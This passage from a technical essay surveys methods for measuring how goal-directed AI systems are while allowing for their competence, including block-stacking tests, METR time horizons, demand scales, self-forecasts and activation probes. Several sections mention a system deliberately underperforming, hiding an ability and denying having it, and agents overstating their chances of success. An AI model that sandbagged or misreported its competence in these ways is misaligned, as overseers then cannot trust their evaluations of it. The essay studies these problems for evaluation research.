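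*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β depend on both the teacher and the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simulated robots on feedback from four simulated teachers, each reliable about a different part of the task. Always asking the teacher with the highest β, instead of a random one, raised the average score from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole. The second improvement could plausibly be luck, because there were only five runs per condition and results differed greatly between runs.

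This shows how much knowing β for each question could help, but it doesn't show that anyone can infer β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman defined the β values themselves and gave them to the program that chose the teachers. They say that real people's expertise is not directly available like this, and that their early attempts to solve the problem suggest it is difficult.

### Competence that changes over time

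Some agents get better at a task while the observer is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer an agent's rewards from its actions alone while the agent is still learning which actions give high rewards. The paper is entirely theoretical and considers two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner is an agent whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, falls towards zero. The observer can learn which action is best by assuming it is the agent's most recent action, but generally cannot learn the size of the rewards. If the agent takes the same action every time, the observer cannot tell whether it values only that action or values all of them equally, because there are no mistakes from which to infer how much worse it considers the other actions.

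The other learner follows the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, but applies it to an estimate of the rewards that improves with experience. Here the observer can use a simple method, which is to count how often the agent has taken each action and set

inferred reward = (log frequency of the action − average log frequency of all actions) / β

plus a constant that is the same for every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on this method's total error. If the learner's own estimates improve quickly enough, and no action becomes too rare, the observer's average error per step shrinks towards zero. Early mistakes are diluted by later, better-informed choices.

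The formula divides by β, so the observer must already know β, and the problem of separating competence from preference remains. In this model the agent's knowledge changes while β stays fixed, which seems a natural way to describe a system that gets feedback as it works.

A short record may not show whether competence is changing. Suppose the invented system got 4 of its first ten choices in B right and 8 of its last ten. The improvement could be due to learning or chance. If the 12 successes had fallen in a random order, at least 8 would have landed in the last ten about one time in 12.

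### A rule for choosing the unit

A sensible rule is to start with one β per agent and split it only when both of these conditions hold:

1. Tests in which the goal is not in dispute show that competence differs between the proposed units.
2. The observer can estimate competence in each unit without relying on the behaviour whose goal is in dispute.

If H1 is only a hypothesis, the forty choices meet neither condition, because the difference between A and B could come from how much the system cares rather than how competent it is. Tests in both domains with an agreed goal could meet both conditions. Splitting B further into individual inputs would require repeated runs or some measurable feature that predicts which inputs are hard. Letting β change over time would likewise require evidence that the system improves.

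If competence differs between the domains but the observer cannot measure it in B, using one β for both is still a mistake. Reporting the combinations of competence and caring that fit (here, those with a product of about 0.4) is better than choosing one arbitrarily.

Before relying on the chosen unit, the observer should also fit the model to a goal that the system clearly does not have. If that goal fits nearly as well as the plausible ones, the model is too flexible to justify attributing a goal to the system. For example, if we already knew that the invented system did not want to fail in B, the 256-to-1 result in favour of that goal would be enough to reject a model that freely fits a separate β to each choice.

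## Estimating competence by domain from separate subtasks

An observer who lets competence vary by domain has to measure it on something other than the behaviour being explained. The fullest attempt so far to do this for language models is *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025). They tested each model on the separate skills that a task requires, worked out how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared this with its actual performance.

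### A score that allows for competence

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Comparing a system with perfect play, as Arghal and colleagues did in their grid world, cannot isolate this, because a weak system gets a low score even when it is doing its best. Everitt and colleagues instead compare the system with the best it could do itself:

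goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return achievable at this competence − random return)

The return is the total reward from a run, and each term is an average over many runs. The random return is the return of a system that chooses every action at random.

A score of 1 means that the system does as well as its competence allows, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse than chance. Unless the system was lucky, a score above 1 means that the observer has misjudged its competence, because no system can do better than its competence allows. A system can score 1 on a task it does badly. For example, a system that is poor at measuring blocks will often build the wrong tower, but it may still be using all the skill it has.

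### The block-stacking method

The tests took place on a simulated table of blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm. A model could measure a block, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions stated that the readings were noisy and that the model could take any number of them.

In the simplest task, Information Gathering, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues calculated the score as follows:

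1. Give the model a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block, and record the error in its final answer. Repeat this many times.
2. Take the true block heights from a real run of the tower task.
3. Add one of the recorded errors, drawn at random, to each block's height. This gives the heights the model might have believed if it had measured as carefully as it did in the separate task.
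4. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and add up their true heights. This is the return of a simulated model that uses its full competence.
5. Choose two blocks at random and add up their heights to get a random return.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 10,000 times and average the results.

Suppose there are three blocks, with heights of 10, 8 and 7.5 cm. The possible towers are 18, 17.5 and 15.5 cm high, so a random choice averages 17 cm. Suppose also that in the separate task, the model's estimates were 1 cm too low, exactly right and 1 cm too high equally often. The simulated model then always uses the tallest block, but it ranks the 7.5 cm block above the 8 cm one in three of the nine possible combinations of errors. Its towers average 17.83 cm. If the model's real towers average 17.5 cm, its score is

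(17.5 − 17) / (17.83 − 17) = 0.6

Compared with perfect play, which would always produce 18 cm, it would have scored only 0.5.

A forum commenter on *GDM paper* asked how Information Gathering could have a score when it has only one subtask. It can because the simulated model does everything else perfectly. It never picks the wrong block after estimating the heights or fumbles the stacking, so any such mistakes by the real model count as a lack of goal-directedness.

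The other three tasks have more subtasks:

- In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The subtasks are listing possible arrangements, calculating their heights and picking the best one.
- In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there is a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia will appear in the reply. Building a specified pair of towers is an extra subtask.
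- The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

The simulations for these tasks chain the subtasks together. In Plan and Execute, for example, the simulation uses as many arrangements as the real model listed, estimates their heights with errors drawn from the real model's, and then makes similar mistakes in choosing and building.

### What the 2025 tests found

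Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used 30 random seeds for each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. These runs came mainly from the smaller models, and excluding them could have raised those models' scores if the models failed to finish because they had stopped pursuing the goal.

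Most models fell short of 1, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Their scores on Information Gathering and the Combined task seemed slightly below 1, but the difference was too small to be certain.

The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably take more readings, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

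No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on it because they built towers about as well within it as they had in the separate test. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored lower because they built specified towers almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the whole task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on two other measures of persistence: how high a model built a tower that kept falling down, and how many readings it took when its only task was to estimate a height.

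These scores are out of date, since newer models have replaced all eight. The test would also be poor at distinguishing today's models. *GDM paper* described it as mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%.

### The score for the forty choices

The same formula can be applied to the invented system. Suppose we test it separately on choices like those in A and B, with a clear instruction to pick the better option, and it gets 98% right in A and 62% in B. If the return is the number of right answers, random choice earns 10 out of 20 in each domain. The scores are

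A: (20 − 10) / (19.6 − 10) = 1.04

B: (12 − 10) / (12.4 − 10) = 0.83

The score in A is above 1 only because the system was slightly lucky. The score in B suggests that the system was mostly trying, but it is almost worthless as evidence because luck would typically move it by about 0.9 in either direction. An indifferent system could easily get the same score. Luck matters this much because, when competence is low, the best achievable return is close to the random one, and the formula divides by the small difference between them.

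The result is much clearer if the system gets 95% right when we test it separately in B. Its score is then (12 − 10) / (19 − 10) = 0.22, and chance would typically change this by only about 0.2. Something must have stopped the system from performing as well as it did in the separate test. Separate subtasks are therefore most useful when competence turns out to be high.

Even then, a score of 0.22 shows indifference only if the system could still have got 95% right during the original choices. If those choices were part of a longer task in which its competence fell to 62%, it could have been trying throughout.

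### Competence that changes with context

The method depends on competence carrying over from the subtask to the larger task. If it doesn't, the formula counts the lost competence as a lack of goal-directedness. In the three-block example, suppose the model's errors grow in the larger task, so that the best average it can achieve is 17.5 cm. Its true score would be 1, but the observer would still report 0.6.

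Jaggedness makes this a serious worry. Competence can change when "front" becomes "left", so an observer has little reason to assume that it will stay the same when a one-step question becomes the first step of a long job.

*LEAD* (2026) makes nearly the same comparison as Everitt and colleagues. It describes the "compositionality gap", the difference between a system's success rate on a whole task and the product of its success rates on the subtasks. If a system succeeds at each of two subtasks 90% of the time, we would expect it to succeed at both 81% of the time. If it succeeds at both only 60% of the time, the gap is 21 percentage points. *LEAD* treats such gaps as failures of multi-step reasoning, whereas Everitt and colleagues would treat a similar shortfall as unused ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, likewise reports that agents often get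 most of the steps right but fail the whole task.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay competent throughout a longer task. They gave models a list that matched common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models didn't have to plan or use outside knowledge. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

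Part of this is because small errors add up over many turns, and a simulation that draws a new error for each turn would account for that. But the models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so an observer who had measured competence on the first turn would conclude that the models gradually stopped trying.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, although very large models hardly declined. When some were wrong, accuracy fell further, even for the very large models, and it kept falling as the share of wrong answers rose. A model's accuracy on the same kind of question therefore depended on the earlier answers.

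Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking results exclude reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. Competence may therefore carry over better in the models people use now than those results suggest.

Conversations can also make a system less consistent. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared how 15 models performed when given an instruction all at once and in pieces over several turns. When the instruction came in pieces, their best-case performance fell by 16% on average, but the spread between their good and bad runs more than doubled. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the comparison with ten newer models that could retrieve documents. In one setting, the spread grew for all ten and best-case performance fell for eight. *Stop Listening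 to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of accuracy in 17 models when the possible answers to medical questions were presented one at a time.

These experiments show that an observer can't assume competence stays fixed when the context changes, though none of them proves that the models were trying equally hard in both conditions.

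### The context-length check

Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked the Gemini models to estimate the height of each block in turn and then build the towers, all in one conversation. Each subtask therefore came after at least as much text as it would have in the real task. If long contexts were the problem, the models should have done about as badly as before.

The models generally did better than on the real task, and often about as well as when the subtasks were separate. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, did worse in the longer context on the Combined task with four or more blocks and, more surprisingly, on Information Gathering with three. For the other Gemini models, context length is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortfall on the real task.

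This result may not apply to other companies' models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting 30,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) of blank space between a problem and its question lowered accuracy on one multiple-choice test by 67.6 percentage points for Claude 3.5 but only 3.9 for Gemini. The block-stacking runs were probably much shorter than that, so length may have mattered less there. Still, nobody checked the OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, whose drop in building skill is one of the clearest in the study. The check also covered only Information Gathering and the Combined task, not Plan and Execute, where that drop appeared.

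Besides changing the length of the context, the check specifies which block to measure next, so the model no longer has to divide the task into steps or decide when to move on. A model that does well in the check but poorly in the real task may have been unwilling to measure carefully or bad at organising the work. Everitt and colleagues reply that the logs nearly always show models with the right approach. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take more readings supports this, since the model had clearly identified what to do. However, in three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

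The check may also remove the effect that Sinha and colleagues found. A model that has just measured block a carefully, because that was its whole task, has an example of careful work in its context when it starts block b. In the real task, a model that took one reading of block a may take one reading of every other block because it is continuing a pattern. Comparing the number of readings of the first block in the check and in the real task could test this. If models already measure that block less in the real task, their earlier behaviour cannot be the cause.

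### Encouragement and consistency

Another way to separate effort from competence is to change the effort. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results on Information Gathering and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. A few words of encouragement are unlikely to teach a model how to measure, so at least some of the shortfall was probably unused ability. But even with encouragement, performance fell far short of the level the simulation predicted. The remaining shortfall could be reluctance that encouragement didn't overcome, or a lack of competence at the larger task.

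Everitt and colleagues also point to the similar ranking of the models across tasks as evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property of each model. This consistency makes it unlikely that the scores are mostly noise. But it doesn't show that the stable property is willingness, because the ranking would also be similar across tasks if some models were consistently better at combining skills.

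The tasks also overlap heavily. All four use the same blocks, two require measuring, and three require dividing the blocks between two towers. A weakness in one skill could therefore lower a model's score on several tasks. Everitt and colleagues say that goal-directedness should ideally be measured on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. Until someone does this, the results give little reason to expect the same order in, say, coding or customer service.

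### Effort in the competence test

Competence tests also require effort. With unlimited readings, any model that can calculate an average could estimate a block's height almost perfectly. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for a single reading, 0.4 cm for the average of four readings, and 0.1 cm for the average of 64. The recorded errors therefore depend heavily on how many readings the model chose to take.

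Everitt and colleagues also use the number of readings in this subtask as a separate measure of goal-directedness, so the same behaviour is evidence of both competence and effort. A model that takes three readings in both the subtask and the larger task will score about 1, even if it could have done better in both. The score therefore measures the model's effort in the larger task relative to its effort in the subtask.

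The paper acknowledges that its method assumes small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. This is plausible for block stacking, where the subtasks are short and the instructions are clear. However, a model that found the larger task more engaging could score above 1. If a system underperforms on purpose, any competence estimate will be too low, because the observer will mistake its deliberately low performance for its best.

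### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the block-stacking test on models from 2026. The closest later work, *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares how 15 current models performed as banking assistants with the performance their benchmark scores predicted. The benchmarks covered seven abilities, such as reasoning, using knowledge and following format instructions. An automated process rated about 1,450 conversations on seven aspects of the assistants' work, including planning, choosing actions and recovering from mistakes.

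Guo and colleagues predicted each company's scores using a statistical model fitted to the other companies' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8 out of 100, 13.7 points below its prediction. Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7, 8.0 points above its prediction. The order of these gaps stayed fairly stable when they split the banking tasks into separate groups.

The predictions are too rough for us to interpret the gaps as differences in effort. They were wrong by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for predicting the average of the other companies' models. General benchmarks also don't test every skill that the job requires, so a model could fall short because it is bad at using banking tools. Everitt and colleagues' subtasks are much closer to the skills used in the larger task. Unlike a score of 1, a gap of zero shows only that the model did as well as others with similar benchmark results. If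 every model used half its ability, the gaps could all be zero.

Guo and colleagues also restarted some conversations from a saved point and let three models continue from the same history. Repeated violations of the bank's rules were more common with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with GLM-5.2, and rare with Claude Fable 5. The order stayed the same when the researchers added an instruction to check the requirements before acting. Because the models started from the same history, their own earlier mistakes could not have caused these differences. The experiment covered only 18 tasks, and AI systems judged the results.

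An observer could improve the block-stacking test by restarting the model from a saved point partway through the larger task and asking it only to estimate the height of the next block. If the model measured carefully, the skill was still available in that context, but if it did badly, the separate test had overestimated its competence there. The question might still prompt more effort, but this test would come closer to measuring competence where the model has to use it.

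### A goal the observer already knows

Everitt and colleagues score how fully a model pursues a goal given in the prompt. They don't try to discover what else it might be pursuing, so a low score is evidence only that the model isn't fully pursuing the stated goal. For example, a model that takes one reading per block might be trying to finish quickly, perhaps because its developers trained it to keep its answers short and complete tasks promptly. It would get the same score if it were indifferent to the height of the tower.

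A high score may also be consistent with more than one goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. They argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because the result depends on how the observer chooses to describe the agent, its goal and its environment.

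They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory help when an agent cannot affect the outcome. In one of their examples, a stone "craves" cheese but cannot move, so doing nothing is the best it can do. Measures based on perfect play may count its inaction as pursuit of the goal. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, the stone's score is zero divided by zero, because its actual, random and best achievable returns are equal. This is an extreme version of the problem in domain B, where low competence made the score almost meaningless.

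In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness without naming a goal. They trained a classifier in small artificial environments to tell whether an agent's behaviour looks more like near-optimal pursuit of some randomly chosen reward or like random behaviour. A positive result suggests that the agent is pursuing something, but it doesn't identify the goal. Everitt and colleagues object that measures like this one also fail to separate goal-directedness from capability, since an agent that pursues its goal badly may look random.

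## Estimating competence input by input

A single success rate for a domain averages over easy and hard inputs, and an observer who can tell them apart learns more from the same behaviour. Suppose that when the invented system is trying, it has a 90% chance of success at six of the 20 choices in domain B and a 50% chance at the other 14. Its average is still 62%. The hard choices are no evidence about what it wants, because an indifferent system would do equally well at them. At an easy choice, a success multiplies the odds on H1 (that the system wants success in B) by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a failure divides them by 5. If H1 is true, the observer reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 42 choices on average, compared with about 150 using one β for all of B.

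If the observer can choose a separate β for each input, almost any goal can be made to fit the behaviour. The observer therefore has to predict which choices are easy for the system without using the disputed behaviour. That prediction has to come from tasks where the goal is agreed, and it has to hold on unfamiliar inputs.

### Difficulty curves

The simplest predictor is a curve that relates success to one measure of difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for a task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits the curve

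P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × ln(h / t)))

where t is the human time, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and s is how steeply success falls with length. METR's own symbol for the slope is β, but it is not the rationality parameter.

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. A success rate of 80% means log odds of ln(4), or 1.39, so

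s = 1.39 / ln(289 / 27) = 0.585

For a one-hour task, the log odds are 0.585 × ln(289/60) = 0.92, or a success rate of about 71%. For an eight-hour task, they are 0.585 × ln(289/480) = −0.30, or about 43%.

METR later enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, gives the same model a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the predicted success rates for tasks of particular lengths changed much less.

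| Human time | Predicted success, late 2025 | Predicted success, later fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 41% |

The period covered by both sets of predictions has now passed. By May 2026 the strongest models were close to the ceiling of this set of tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

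The shape of the curve is also doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The original curve for Opus 4.5 shows the failure rate rising from 5% to 21% over that range, so it probably understates the failure rate on two-minute tasks, overstates it on half-hour ones, or both.

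Occasional failures at very easy tasks distort the curve further. METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without the easy failures.

METR tested how well such curves predict unfamiliar tasks by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results for the missing family. Of about a dozen kinds of curve, one that gave every model the same slope predicted best. With only about 230 tasks, a separate slope for each model seems to have added more noise than information.

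### Why tasks of equal length differ

A curve can leave out large differences between tasks of similar length, as an example on METR's page shows. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts at each would all have the same result on only about 3% of them.

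Some of this scatter comes from errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. If a nominal one-hour task really takes three hours, the original curve's prediction for Opus 4.5 falls from 71% to 57%. If it takes 20 minutes, the prediction rises to 83%. The times for long tasks are even less reliable, because METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

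Another part of the scatter arises because some tasks are harder or easier for all AI systems than the time they take people would suggest. The rest comes from the particular model's uneven competence. An observer who uses only the curve assigns about the same chance of success to the tasks GPT-5 always solves and the ones it never solves, and may then mistake its consistent failures for a lack of interest.

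The curve also changes between kinds of task. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that gap applied to Opus 4.5 and the slope stayed the same, its predicted success at a one-hour task would drop from 71% for software to between 15% and 22% for operating a computer by sight. Some sensible measures of difficulty also fail to predict success. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, although expensive jobs should usually take longer.

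Real work may differ even from benchmark tasks in the same field. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that METR-style curves greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

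### Item response theory

METR sets each task's difficulty in advance. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, estimates difficulty from the results instead. A common version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates able systems from less able ones. An item is a single question or task. Given the results of many systems on many items, a statistician can estimate all of these numbers together.

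An observer who needs to predict a system's behavior on a new input has no results from which to estimate that input's difficulty. Difficulty estimates also depend on which other systems took the test.

A single ability per system is also too simple when competence is uneven. If a is positive, the more able system should do better on every item. But in Jiang and Zhai's logic problems, GPT-4.1 did better than Qwen3.5-27B on "front" and "behind" and worse on "left" and "right". With one ability per model, no choice of difficulties can reproduce both results.

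### Matching demands to abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by rating what each question requires. Its rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, a question about someone's false belief might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

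A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The ratings depend only on the question, so they are available even for questions that no system has attempted.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is well above the system's ability.

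To make more precise predictions, they trained a statistical model for each AI system to turn a question's ratings into a probability of success. They judged the predictions by AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate AI systems.

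| Questions | AUROC from demand ratings | Calibration error | AUROC from a language model trained on the question text | AUROC from demand ratings, OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The demand ratings did no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they carried over better to new ones. A third predictor, based on the average meaning of the words in a question, fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, which is slightly worse than guessing.

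An observer needs to check both calibration error and AUROC. The model o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that gave every question an 84% chance would have no calibration error. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and using it would be equivalent to using a single β. A predictor can still be useful without a very high AUROC. The one imagined for domain B at the start, with six easy choices and 14 hard ones, would have an AUROC of only 0.68, yet it cut the number of choices needed from 150 to 42. If a demand profile works as well on the disputed behaviour as it did on new benchmarks, it should help considerably.

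That is uncertain for current systems. The strongest model in the study was o1, which is long out of date, and the battery had few questions hard enough to challenge it. The drop on new benchmarks was also largest for models that reason before answering, as most leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in what the questions cover, and they expect harder, more varied questions to help. The battery also included few tasks in which a system acts over many steps, the kind of task where an observer is most likely to ask about goals.

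### Inferring reliability from nearby inputs

An observer can also ask how a system did on similar inputs. Gans gives a mathematical model of how far this can go. He places tasks along a line, so that nearby tasks are similar, and assumes that the correct answer wanders randomly as one moves along it. The AI system knows the correct answer at scattered points and draws a straight line between them. At a task between two known points, the variance of its error is

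variance = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / (distance between the points)

This is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8, and 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2. It is 0.875 one unit from the edge of the longer gap. A system can therefore be reliable on one task and poor on another a short distance away.

Gans compares the gaps to spans of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on at any moment averages 6.8 metres. When the known points fall at random, a typical task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap. An observer who tests one input from every gap and averages the results will therefore overestimate the system's competence on the inputs it receives.

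Adding known points shortens the gaps without making them more equal. If the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. In this model, a more capable system makes smaller errors everywhere on average, but its errors vary just as much relative to their average size.

Knowing where a system is reliable can be valuable. Suppose a user would only break even by relying on the system for every task. Gans's formula implies that if they could see each task's error variance and skip the tasks where it is too high, they would gain about a third of the value of perfect answers.

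Real users don't see the known points and have to learn where the system is reliable by trying tasks. Gans models this with Gaussian process regression, which estimates reliability at a new input from tested inputs and gives more weight to similar ones. He shows that learning is slow when tasks can differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly, both of which seem likely for language models.

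Gans's paper is theoretical and assumes that the user already knows which tasks are similar. Identifying similar tasks may be the hardest part in practice, since problems that look alike to people, such as the "front" and "left" ones, can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The demand scales are one possible measure of similarity, since two questions with the same profile should be about equally hard for a given system.

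### Asking the system for a forecast

A system may have more information about its own competence than an observer does, so the observer can ask it to predict whether it will succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) shows a model only the task's instructions, asks five times for its probability of success, and averages the answers. It then compares this forecast with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and a lower score is better.

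The forecasts can be badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found agents that succeeded at 22% of tasks but predicted 77% success. If such an agent gave 77% for every task, its Brier score would be 0.47, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

An observer who overestimates a system's competence can mistake inability for indifference. Suppose the observer believes that the invented system, when trying, has a 90% chance of getting each easy choice in B right. If the real chance is below about 73%, the failures will on average outweigh the successes as evidence, and more data will push the observer towards the conclusion that the system doesn't care.

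If an agent overestimates its chance of success by a constant amount, an observer can correct its forecasts by comparing past ones with results. Forecasts that don't distinguish successes from failures are harder to correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' forecasts before a task tended to make this distinction better than their reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. The best-calibrated estimates came from asking the agent to look for bugs in the work.

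*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' success varied greatly between tasks based on the same dataset, so a good result on one task was a poor predictor of results on another. This is a reason to estimate competence for each task rather than once for a whole subject. However, asking the models to rate their own skill from a description of the task was a comparatively unreliable way to get such estimates.

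Some methods require a new forecast at every step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to estimate the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. Such forecasts are sensible for deciding when to stop an agent but risky for attributing a goal, because they depend partly on the behaviour in dispute. A system that gave up halfway could correctly forecast failure, and an observer would take the low forecast as evidence that the system could not do the task.

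A forecast made in advance has a similar weakness if the system already intends to fail. The observer can ask how well the system would do if it tried its best, but has to trust the answer, and a system with a reason to hide an ability also has a reason to deny having it.

### Reading a forecast from activations

Probes can forecast whether a system will succeed without relying on its answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded models' activations after the models had read a question but before they began to answer. They trained a linear probe on trivia questions to predict from these activations whether the answer would be correct. Across three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe also worked on other kinds of knowledge question, and it predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

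The signal gets weaker when a model reasons before answering, perhaps because success then depends partly on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid-world experiments. With high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, while a more flexible one reached 0.76. However, an observer who wants a β for each input needs to predict the model's success rate instead of a simple success or failure. On that task, the flexible probe's accuracy fell more than the linear probe's at high effort.

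Probes can also learn the wrong feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true failed on simple negations. They may have picked up another feature that correlated with truth in their training data. Similarly, a probe for success might instead detect familiar topics, and would then mislead the observer about a difficult question on a familiar topic. Testing the probe on tasks unlike its training data can expose this problem.

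### From a success probability to β

For a choice between two options, converting a predicted success probability p takes one step:

β × (value difference) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a 90% probability of success means β = 2.2, and 50% means β = 0. The success rate determines only the product of β and the value difference, so the value difference has to come from the agreed goal of the test.

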